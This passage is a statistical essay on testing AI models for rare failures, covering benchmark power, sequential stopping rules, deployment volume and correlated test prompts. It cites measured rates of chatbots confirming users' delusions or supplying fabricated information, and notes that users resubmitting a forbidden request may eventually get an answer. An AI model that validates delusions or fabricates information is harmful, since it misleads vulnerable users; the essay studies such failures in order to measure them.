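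Kaur uses likelihood ratios to ask which matters more, a clean result or one observed failure. In each row of the table below, a tester runs 520 prompts, the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, and compares a given harm rate with half that rate. The odds follow from Kaur's figures:

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
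| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

One failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the higher of the two error rates is 0.133 percent. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result below that rate and weaker evidence above it. When the two error rates differ by a factor of two, the balance occurs at a higher rate of about 0.69/n, where n is the number of tests in the benchmark, so a benchmark ten times larger would lower it to 0.0133 percent.

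Kaur presents the top row as a defence of benchmarks because, at a harm rate of 1 percent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence (on a logarithmic scale) as one failure. That is correct, but both results favour the lower of the two rates being compared, since a model with a 1 percent harm rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts. At the lowest harm rates, one failure carries more evidence than a clean result, mainly because the clean result carries so little. The failure never favours the higher rate by more than 2 to 1, which is the ratio between the two rates.

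The evidence needed depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Kaur describes a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. This regulator should require evidence that favors the lower failure rate by 100 to 1. If the two rates being compared are 1 and 0.5 percent, 915 prompts without a failure provide that evidence. Rates ten times lower require 9,204 prompts, and rates a hundred times lower require 92,097.

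These figures show how strongly a clean result favours the better system, but not how rarely a clean result occurs. A model with a harm rate of 0.5 percent has only a 1 percent chance of getting through 915 prompts without a failure. Whenever one rate is half the other, a clean result that favours the better system by 100 to 1 will occur in only about one in 100 tests of that system. Unless the rule allowed a few failures, the regulator would reject nearly every model that deserved to pass.

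A procedure that provokes failures more often can provide the same evidence with much less testing. Kaur gives an invented example of a red-teaming campaign, in which experts attack a model with prompts they keep adapting. The campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. That is as much evidence for safety as about 4,400 clean prompts provide when the rates compared are 0.1 and 0.05 percent. The whole campaign counts as one test even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. To use this argument, a laboratory has to measure how often its campaigns succeed against a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report this.

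### The power of existing safety tests

Kaur also calculated whether eight widely used test suites are large enough to detect an improvement from a harm rate of 1 percent in one model to 0.5 percent in another. Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons for each suite and counted how often a one-sided test found the difference. This share, called the test's power, ranges from 14.9 percent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3 percent for SafetyBench, with 2,100. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, reaches 18.7 percent and AdvBench 22.6 percent. A two-sided test with 80 percent power would need 4,670 prompts for each model. If the starting rate were 8 percent instead of 1, half of the suites would be large enough.

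These percentages depend on the size of the suites, not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates, because published estimates for leading models are sparse, and applied the same rates to every suite, although the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, which makes suites built from reworded versions of the same request look more informative than they are. Kaur says better estimates of harm rates could change the specific percentages but not the broad conclusion that such suites are adequate for rates around 1 percent and inadequate for rates around 0.01 percent. Adequate here means able to bound a single rate. Seven of the eight suites would rule out a rate of 1 percent if they found no failures, but none has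 80 percent power to detect a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

The best-known problem with low statistical power is that tests miss real differences. If a company halves its model's harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent and tests the old and new models on 250 prompts each, it will find no significant improvement 85 percent of the time. In about 17 percent of comparisons, the improved model will fail more often in the test than the old one.

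A test that is too small also exaggerates the improvements it detects. With 250 prompts, the smallest statistically significant improvement is from three failures with the old model to none with the new one. If the new model halves the harm rate, nearly nine out of ten comparisons that detect the improvement show no failures from the new model, so the company would see an apparent drop of 100 percent.

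And many significant results will be false alarms. Suppose the company tests 100 updates in this way, and 20 of them halve the harm rate while the other 80 change nothing. It should expect to detect three of the real improvements and to raise four false alarms. If it announces only these seven results, readers can't tell which are real.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Phantom Gains*, when they tested whether self-training, in which a model learns from its own selected answers, made Qwen3-8B less likely to refuse harmful requests. In a trial with 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points, in line with earlier reports that such training erodes safety. They then wrote 50 prompts, sampled four answers to each, and ran the whole test three times on the same saved models, so any difference between runs could come only from chance in the sampling.

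In the three runs, refusals fell by 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points for the type of self-training that raised the original alarm. For another type, which trains the model on the answer it gives most often, they fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point fall was statistically significant. A team that had done only that run could have published a finding that self-training damages safety. If it had done only one of the other two, it could have reported no effect, with equally little justification.

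Xu and colleagues calculate that 50 prompts can reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, and conclude that any real change is smaller than that. This conclusion is slightly too strong. The test would catch an 11-point change only four times in five, which is weaker than a 95 percent bound, and the confidence interval from the statistically significant run extends to a fall of nearly 20 points. Xu and colleagues recommend a test several times larger, with more prompts and not just more answers to the same ones.

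Xu and colleagues also demonstrate an easy safeguard, comparing a model with itself. They gave the same untrained model 200 mathematics problems twice, taking one answer to each problem each time. Between the two runs, the model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six. A developer can use this check to learn how much test results vary when the model stays the same.

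### Stopping early

A tester who fixes the number of tests in advance often keeps testing long after the answer is clear. If a chatbot fails on three of the first ten prompts in a 93-prompt test, few people would want to see the other 83 results before rejecting it. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives a rule for when to stop. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every test and stops when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit.

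To decide between error rates of 5 and 0.3 percent with a 5 percent chance of each mistake, the tester starts with a ratio of 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.003, or 16.7, and each success by 0.95/0.997, or 0.953. The tester concludes that the rate is 5 percent if the ratio reaches 19, and 0.3 percent if it falls to 1/19. The tester can accept the chatbot after 61 successes in a row. Each failure raises the number of successes needed by about 58, and two failures within the first 57 tests are enough to reject the chatbot. The test takes about 42 prompts on average if the true rate is 5 percent and about 72 if it is 0.3 percent, compared with 93 for the fixed test.

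The saving is similar for rates that are harder to tell apart. To decide between 0.3 and 0.6 percent with the same error probabilities, a fixed test of one system takes about 5,200 prompts. Wald's approximate formulas for a sequential test give an average of about 2,900 prompts if the rate is 0.3 percent and 2,300 if it is 0.6 percent. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* describes a saving of about half as typical when both error probabilities are 3 percent or less. If the true rate lies between the two candidates, the sequential test takes more prompts on average, about 4,100 in the worst case here, and a single run can take well over 5,200.

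Stopping early does not change how the number of tests grows as failures become rarer. Even if the system never fails, the sequential test needs 977 prompts before it can stop and accept a failure rate of 0.3 percent over 0.6 percent. For 0.03 and 0.06 percent, this minimum and both averages are ten times larger. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error probabilities as low needs fewer observations on average, so a different stopping rule can't avoid this growth.

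Testers who stop early without such a rule get more false alarms. Running an ordinary significance test after each tenth of the data, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the probability of a false alarm from 5 to about 19 percent. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that a tester who keeps collecting data and retesting without limit is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually, even when there is none.

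Anytime-valid methods let the tester check the results after every test and stop at any time. Zhou and colleagues explain them as betting. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of 5 percent starts with one dollar and bets on each test that the rate is really 0.3 percent. A success multiplies the money by 1.05 and a failure divides it by 16.7. If the rate is in fact 5 percent, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the tester continues. Reaching 20 dollars is evidence against 5 percent at the usual 1-in-20 standard. With no failures, this takes 63 tests, only four more than the fixed test. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this method is the same as Wald's test without the lower limit, so a tester who loses money can't conclude that the rate is 5 percent without placing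 a separate bet in the other direction.

These methods save the most queries when the difference is large. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses one to catch services that secretly replace the AI model a customer has paid for. The test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the service sent 30 percent of requests to a different-sized model from the same family, and after about 68 when it sent them to an unrelated model. When the only change was a setting that controls how random the answers are, the test reached a verdict within its 200-query limit less than 1 percent of the time.

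Savings in trials reported for common outcomes may not carry over to rare ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine evaluations, it saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned trials without materially changing the scores. It stopped each evaluation when the interval around the estimate was no more than 5 percentage points wide. That width is reasonable for a model that succeeds half the time, but an interval from 0 to 5 percent would contain nearly every rate discussed here.

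Pilditch recognises that testing may stop before a rare event appears, so when the measured rate is below 1 percent, the tool by default requires an interval 1 percentage point wide, a fifth of the usual width. This is still too wide to separate 0.3 from 0.6 percent. The nine evaluations never triggered this safeguard because their lowest rate was about 5 percent, but Pilditch checked it separately.

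Zhou and colleagues sometimes needed only about 20 cases to reach a firm conclusion, fewer than the sample sizes above, because the failures they were looking for were common. They searched for groups of inputs, each at least 5 percent of the total, on which a system performs badly. In one example, a system extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. They required 83 percent accuracy, and the system achieved 58 percent in its worst category. An auditor who already knows to sample only from that category is comparing a failure rate of 42 percent with a limit of 17 percent, and the betting calculation gives an average of roughly 20 cases.

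Like any test built from hard cases, such an audit can't estimate the overall failure rate, and passing it is harder to interpret than failing it. Zhou and colleagues built a weakness in chemistry into a simulated system and audited it with several strategies. Strategies with a sampling plan fixed in advance often missed the weakness, so the system passed. That verdict was statistically correct for the particular audit, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could easily mistake it for proof that the system was robust.

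## How large-scale use turns a low error rate into many harms

After a system passes its tests and goes into use, the harm it does depends on both how often it fails and its volume, which is the number of times people use it in a given period.

expected failures = error rate × volume

expected harm = expected failures × average severity

A chatbot with a 5 percent error rate that answers 10,000 questions will produce about 500 failures. One with a 0.3 percent error rate that answers 100 million questions will produce about 300,000. The second chatbot's error rate is about one-seventeenth of the first's, but it produces 600 times as many failures. The severity of each failure can be measured in dollars, hours of lost work or injuries, depending on the use.

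A hundred million uses is a small number for a popular chatbot. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each sent just one message a week, they would send 100 million messages in about 14 hours.

Chance matters much less at this scale than in a test. If failures are independent, the second chatbot's total will almost always be within about 1,100 of 300,000 failures. In a test of 300 prompts, the same chatbot fails 0.9 times on average, and the tester may easily see no failures or three. After release, the number of failures is uncertain mainly because nobody knows the failure rate.

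Some failures are so bad that even one is unacceptable, and then the number to watch is the chance of at least one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the aggregate risk. Queries differ in how likely they are to go wrong, so they multiply the separate chances of success:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful output is easy to confuse with the expected number of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model will produce one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63 percent.

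To keep the chance of any failure in 100 million uses below 5 percent, the failure rate has to be below about one in two billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take nearly six billion tests without a failure, or 58 times the number of uses. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries.

### Which error rates do the most damage after a clean test

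Suppose a developer tests every candidate system on 300 prompts and releases it only if it never fails. People then use each released system 100 million times. A candidate with failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, by the clean-result formula, and causes 100 million × p failures if it passes. The average over all candidates with that rate, counting the rejected ones as causing none, is

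expected failures = 100,000,000 × p × (1 − p)³⁰⁰

| Failure rate | Chance of release | Failures if released | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00002% | 5,000,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 1,000,000 | 49,000 |
| 0.3% | 40.6% | 300,000 | 122,000 |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 100,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.01% | 97.0% | 10,000 | 9,700 |

Most of the expected harm comes from candidates with failure rates in the middle of the table. The candidate with the highest rate does almost no harm to the public because it is almost never released, while the one with the lowest rate is nearly always released but seldom fails. After accounting for each one's chance of release, a candidate with a 0.3 percent failure rate is expected to cause more than 100,000 times as many failures as one with a 5 percent rate.

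The rate that does the most damage depends on the size of the test. For n tests, the slope of p(1 − p)ⁿ is

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 − (n + 1)p]

This is zero when p = 1/(n + 1), so the peak for 300 tests is at 1/301, or 0.33 percent. At that rate, the test produces about one failure on average. Raising a failure rate by 1 percent of its value adds 1 percent to the failures after release and lowers the chance of release by about np percent, where np is the expected number of failures in the test. The added failures outweigh the lower chance of release only when np is below one.

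At the peak, the expected number of failures is just under volume/(e × n), where volume is the number of uses, n is the number of tests and e is about 2.718. For 300 tests and 100 million uses, this is about 123,000 failures. Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the peak and moves it to a lower failure rate. To keep expected failures below 1,000 whatever the candidate's failure rate, the developer would need about 37,000 tests.

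Bishop and Bloomfield derived this result, which predates chatbots, for software that runs continuously in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. Bishop (2002) extended it to separate tests in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. It appeals to engineers because it gives a worst case even when the failure rate is unknown.

But the limit of 123,000 applies only before the test. A candidate with a 1 percent failure rate that passes will cause a million failures. To say how reliable a system is once it has passed, an analyst needs a prior, as in the conservative Bayesian method described earlier. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, address this problem by taking a collection of priors and finding the lowest probability of future failure-free operation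 that any of them gives.

In practice, a developer's candidates have many different failure rates. Suppose the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10 percent, so that as many candidates fall between 0.01 and 0.1 percent as between 0.1 and 1 percent. Half the candidates then have rates between 0.01 and 1 percent, and these candidates cause 92 percent of the failures that reach users.

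The calculation assumes that one failure blocks release. If the developer tolerates one failure in the 300 tests, the peak rises to about 280,000 expected failures, at a failure rate of 0.54 percent. More often, a developer who sees a failure fixes its cause and continues testing. Bishop and Bloomfield developed their theory for this case. It treats a program as a set of N separate faults, each of which engineers remove as soon as it causes a failure. After n tests, each fault can contribute at most 1/(en) to the failure rate, so the program's failure rate is at most N/(en). With 50 faults and 300 tests, that limit is 6 percent of uses, or six million failures in 100 million uses.

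The true figure should usually be lower, because the worst case requires all 50 faults to have nearly the same rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' rates are spread over five orders of magnitude, the failure rate could be about a quarter of the limit. They compared the theory with experimental programs containing 31 known faults, and most of the measured times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum. However, the limit rises in proportion to the number of times engineers need to see a fault before they can fix it. Retraining an AI model could also remove one fault and create another. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a new fault only causes a temporary setback, but that argument relies on a long period of use after the change.

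The calculation also assumes that volume does not depend on the failure rate. People would probably abandon a chatbot that failed 5 percent of the time long before its hundred-millionth use, but such a chatbot adds almost nothing to the total anyway. At 0.3 percent, a user might see hundreds of responses without noticing a failure and would have little reason to leave. If people give more work to systems that seem reliable, volume will be highest where the failure rate is low, and the peak will move towards even rarer failures.

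Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. Bishop analyzes a tiny program with one shared segment and two branches, where testing sent 99 percent of runs down one branch and 1 percent down the other. When users ran both branches equally often, the worst-case failure rate rose 17-fold, because the rarely tested branch ran 50 times as often as in the tests.

### One user, one agent

Failures add up for individuals too. A person who sends a chatbot 25 messages a week sends 1,000 in forty weeks. If the chatbot fails in 0.3 percent of its responses, that person will receive three failures on average over that time, and has a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one.

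The 95 percent figure assumes that every user faces the same risk. Suppose instead that all the failures fall on one user in a hundred, perhaps because only those users ask about a subject the model handles badly, and that the chatbot fails on 30 percent of their messages. Over 1,000 messages each, those users get about 300 failures apiece and everyone else gets none. The expected total is the same, since expected failures add up whether or not they are independent, but the chance that a randomly chosen user gets any failures drops from 95 percent to 1 percent.

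One error by an AI agent can spoil all the later steps in a task. If an agent makes an error in 0.3 percent of its steps, and the steps are independent, a task of 200 steps has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one error. If nobody corrects the errors, the task fails that often.

Far fewer tasks fail when the agent corrects its own errors. If it repairs half of its errors before they do damage, 26 percent of tasks fail, and if it repairs 80 percent, 11 percent fail. The evidence on whether agents do this is mixed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents rarely notice or recover from their first mistake, and usually continue to the end from a corrupted state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent built on GPT-4, an older model, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall but only 57.2 percent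 after a failed edit.

Errors may also come in clusters. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how often models lost track of the state of a problem during long chains of reasoning. The error rate was 3.1 percent after a correct step and 8.9 percent after an error. For a given average error rate, a run is more likely to contain no errors when errors cluster than when they are independent, because more of the errors occur in runs that have already gone wrong. However, clustering makes recovery harder in the runs that do contain an error.

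In *APIFlow-Bench*, the formula that assumes steps are independent accurately predicted how often agents passed two-step chains, but agents passed far more twenty-step chains than it predicted. Failures were concentrated in the final delivery and in steps that interacted badly with what the agent had done before.

Researchers still disagree about whether the risk of failure per step stays constant over a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that it does, measuring a task's length by the time a human would need. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the risk is 0.3 percent per step, the half-life is 231 steps, but the agent could complete only 74 steps with 80 percent reliability and three with 99 percent.

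Ord has since concluded that agents' risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing success rates across different tasks can't show whether it does. If half of all tasks carry a risk of 0.1 percent per step and the other half 1 percent, the average risk at the start is 0.55 percent. After 200 steps, most of the higher-risk tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is 0.23 percent, even though no individual task has become safer. The 45 percent figure is therefore best used as a reference point for an agent whose failure rate on whole tasks nobody has measured.

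### Measured rates at current volumes

Journalists have multiplied error rate by search volume to estimate the number of wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an analysis by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from a benchmark of factual questions, and 91 percent of the answers were correct, up from 85 percent with an earlier model. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* combines this result with Google's more than five trillion searches a year and estimates tens of millions of possibly wrong answers an hour.

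Nine percent of five trillion searches a year is about 51 million an hour, but the error rate should be applied to the number of AI answers, not the number of searches. If one search in five produced an AI answer, the total would be about 10 million errors an hour. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary searches, many of which are only meant to find a website. Google replied that the study had "serious holes". Millions of errors an hour is plausible, but these figures don't support a more precise estimate.

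Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured rates in real use. They used AI classifiers to check 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", which includes cases where the model confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations.

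A tester who read 300 of these conversations at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding such a case. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. They consider that number of conversations conservative, but the chatbot is hypothetical, and another company's users might bring different problems.

The harm is called "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the model had written. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 percent, or 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day at the same volume. Sharma and colleagues think these are probably underestimates, because people who regret following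 the model's advice may never return to say so.

The 0.048 percent represents around 700 conversations, so sampling error is small, with a 95 percent interval of 0.045 to 0.052 percent. The classifiers are a larger source of doubt. More than 95 percent of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that measure counts the two as agreeing even when a human would rate a conversation moderate and the classifier rates it severe.

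Multiplying by an average rate can also give a misleading estimate, because rates vary by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. A company that launched a relationship adviser with a million conversations a day should therefore expect about 80,000 of them a day to have this potential, far more than the average for all of Claude's users would suggest.

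OpenAI's figures on users in distress are harder to use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied these shares by 800 million users and got 1.2 million people a week in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third. If the shares have not changed, 1.2 billion users would mean 1.8 million people a week in each of the first two groups and 840,000 in the third.

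These people are in a risky situation, and the figures do not tell us how many of them received a bad answer. To calculate that, we would need a second rate:

expected bad answers = messages in risky situations × share of those messages answered badly

OpenAI doesn't say how often responses in real use fall short of its standards. It reports that an update reduced that rate by about 65 percent for mental health emergencies and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 percent for emotional reliance. A 65 percent reduction could be from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 0.1 percent to 0.035 percent. If 1.2 million people each sent one relevant message, there would be 42,000 bad answers at the higher final rate and 420 at the lower one.

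OpenAI's test results cannot fill the gap. Automated graders judged 91 percent of the updated model's responses acceptable on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Applying the other 9 percent to 1.2 million would therefore give a meaningless figure of 108,000.

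ChatGPT's users grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion. If the number of users in distress grew in proportion, it rose by half. A 65 percent fall in the rate of bad answers would then leave 53 percent (0.35 × 1.5) of the original number, so growth in use would have cancelled more than a quarter of the improvement. If use had nearly tripled, the number of bad answers would not have fallen at all.

Counting by message can also miss failures in these cases. OpenAI points out in a later update that signs of danger may be spread over several messages in an otherwise ordinary conversation. A response that looks acceptable by itself can be a failure given what the user wrote an hour earlier.

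### Objections to counting failures

A system's benefits grow with use, as its harms do, so a large number of failures does not by itself show that the system does more harm than good. Suppose each use is worth 10 cents to the user and each failure costs $20. The benefits exceed the harms if the failure rate is below 0.5 percent, however many times people use the system. At 0.3 percent, 100 million uses bring $10 million in benefits and $6 million in harm.

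This objection is right about whether to release a system whose failure rate is known, but volume matters because the rate is not known. If the true rate is 0.6 percent, the same 100 million uses produce a net loss of $2 million. A test to decide between 0.3 and 0.6 percent takes about 5,200 prompts and would cost around $10,000 at two dollars a prompt, which is worth spending to avoid a loss of that size. For a system with only 10,000 uses, the loss would be $200 and the test would not be worth running. The calculation also adds up gains and losses across different people, and the ten cents that each other user gains does not compensate someone badly hurt by a failure.

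Others object that a system should be compared with what people would have done without it. If human workers make the same error 1 percent of the time, replacing them with a system that fails 0.3 percent of the time prevents 700,000 failures in 100 million uses. The AI Overviews analysis is open to this criticism because, as The Decoder observes, it did not examine whether ordinary search results would have given people better answers. Similarly, someone in distress at night may have no one to talk to if a chatbot is not available.

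A fair comparison must subtract the errors that would have happened without AI, separately for each kind of use. Because AI is cheap, much of its use is additional. Suppose that 20 million of the 100 million uses replace human work with a 1 percent error rate, and the other 80 million would not have happened at all. The system makes 60,000 errors where people would have made 200,000, but it makes 240,000 more in the new uses, so total errors rise by 100,000. The new uses may well be worth it, but the drop in errors where AI replaced people can't be used to justify them. The subtraction also works only if the errors are equally serious, and a system that makes fewer mistakes than a person may make stranger ones.

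Many failures do no harm, or someone catches them in time. If that is true of 99 percent, only 3,000 of the 300,000 failures cause harm. This is a fair objection to quoting the number of failures alone, but the formula for expected harm already accounts for it through average severity.

Some of the evidence on how often users catch errors is discouraging. Oumi found that 56 percent of the correct AI Overviews could not be verified from the sources they linked to, up from 37 percent with the earlier model, so a user who checked those sources would often have been unable to tell whether an answer was correct. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and users who like a bad answer are unlikely to correct or report it.

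Average severity can also depend on a few very bad cases. Suppose that of every 1,000 failures, 999 cost $1 each and one costs $10,000. Among 300,000 failures, the 300 expensive ones account for 91 percent of the total cost. They occur in three of every million uses, and a developer would need a million tests without one to show that the rate was no higher than that. A test just large enough to measure the overall failure rate would almost certainly include none of them, so the developer would estimate the average cost of a failure at $1 instead of $11.

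Another objection is that multiplying the error rate by the number of uses understates the danger, because it treats failures as independent even though everyone uses the same model. If the model gives one person a wrong answer, it is likely to give the same wrong answer to someone else who asks the same question, so a second opinion from it adds little. Failures can also happen all at once. A 0.3 percent chance that a faulty update spoils all 100 million uses has the same expected number of failures as a steady error rate of 0.3 percent, but hospitals or banks that could cope with scattered errors might not cope if every use failed together.

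So the expected number needs an estimate of the worst plausible case alongside it. One advantage of a shared model is that the developer can correct a fault for everyone at once, whereas a mistaken belief held by a thousand professionals has to be corrected in each of them. But somebody has to recognise the fault first, and with 100 million uses a day and a 0.3 percent failure rate, each day before the repair adds 300,000 failures.

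## Why repeated and related test cases count for less

If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer every time someone asks a certain question, a tester who asks that question a hundred times learns about only one question. The sample sizes given so far apply only if every test case is an independent draw. Testers often break this condition, because rerunning or rewording an old prompt takes less work than writing a new one.

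Suppose two chatbots each fail in 0.3 percent of their responses. The first has a 0.3 percent chance of failing on any prompt, while the second always fails on 0.3 percent of prompts and never on the rest. A tester gives each chatbot the same 100 prompts 100 times, which produces 10,000 outputs per chatbot and, on average, 30 failures. The first chatbot will almost surely fail at least once. The second will fail only if the 100 prompts include one it always fails on, which has a probability of 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26 percent. In the other 74 percent of tests, the tester sees 10,000 good outputs. A tester who applied the rule of three to those outputs would put the failure rate below 0.03 percent, a tenth of its true value.

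The table adds a chatbot between these extremes and shows the chance of seeing at least one failure when the tester divides 10,000 outputs in different ways:

| Test | Every prompt fails 0.3% of the time | 3% of prompts fail 10% of the time | 0.3% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, 1 run each | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 runs each | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95.0% |
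| 100 prompts, 100 runs each | over 99.9% | 95.2% | 26.0% |
| 1 prompt, 10,000 runs | over 99.9% | 3.0% | 0.3% |

With one run per prompt, the binomial formula holds for all three chatbots, and the test can't tell them apart.

### What more runs reveal, and what only more prompts reveal

The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that the model fails on any one run of a fixed prompt. A system's failure rate is the average of this probability over the prompts it will receive. Running one prompt many times measures only that prompt's probability, so it cannot reveal failures on prompts that are not in the test. If a prompt fails 0.3 percent of the time, a tester needs 998 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail. Angell and colleagues took 10,000 samples per prompt.

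Developers benefit from knowing each prompt's failure probability as well as the average. If every prompt fails 0.3 percent of the time, a user who keeps resubmitting a forbidden request has an even chance of getting an answer within 231 attempts. Resubmitting doesn't help if 0.3 percent of prompts always fail and the rest never do. Taking the majority of three answers would cut the first chatbot's failure rate to about 0.003 percent but wouldn't change the second's. Engineers could repair the second by finding the prompts that fail.

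Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of chance variation in a measured rate:

variance = (variation between prompts + variation within prompts / runs per prompt) / number of prompts

The variance is the square of the standard error. More runs per prompt shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more prompts shrink both. In Miller's example, per-prompt probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Running each prompt twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times halves it, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

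### The design effect

Survey statisticians faced this problem long before chatbots, because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. They measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here n is the total number of outputs and m is the number in each group, such as the runs of one prompt or the rewordings of one request. The symbol ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if two outputs from the same group are no more likely to share a result than two from different groups, and 1 if outputs in the same group always share a result.

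For the three chatbots in the table, ρ is 0, about 0.1 and 1, so the test with 100 prompts and 100 runs each has an effective sample size of 10,000, about 940 and 100, respectively. As m grows, the effective size of a single group approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With ρ at 0.1, a million runs of one prompt give no more information about the overall rate than ten separate prompts would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the same limit in AI models that grade answers. Ten ratings of the same answer were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

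The formula also shows how to divide a budget between new prompts and repeated runs. If a new prompt costs no more than another run of an old one, one run per prompt gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. If writing a prompt costs c times as much as running and grading it once, the best number of runs per prompt is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). For a prompt that costs $10 to write and 10 cents to run and grade, that is 30 runs if ρ is 0.1 and 10 runs if ρ is 0.5. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark whose questions already exist, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80 percent of the variance to differences between questions, so under its method the budget goes to new questions before new wordings.

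### Paraphrases of a common template

Suppose a tester writes 30 requests in ten wordings each, making 300 prompts. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, and the 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones. If ρ is 0.74, they count as about 39.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many versions of a school mathematics problem by changing the names and numbers in a template. When a small model answered 100 problems drawn from 100 templates, its score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the score varied by 9.2 points. The usual 95 percent interval, which treats the problems as independent, then contained the true score only about half the time.

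Other groupings matter far less. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.04 for tasks from the same project. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Since ρ was 0.04 in this case and 0.74 in the other, a tester has to measure it rather than guess.

### Why the effective size does not belong in an exact bound

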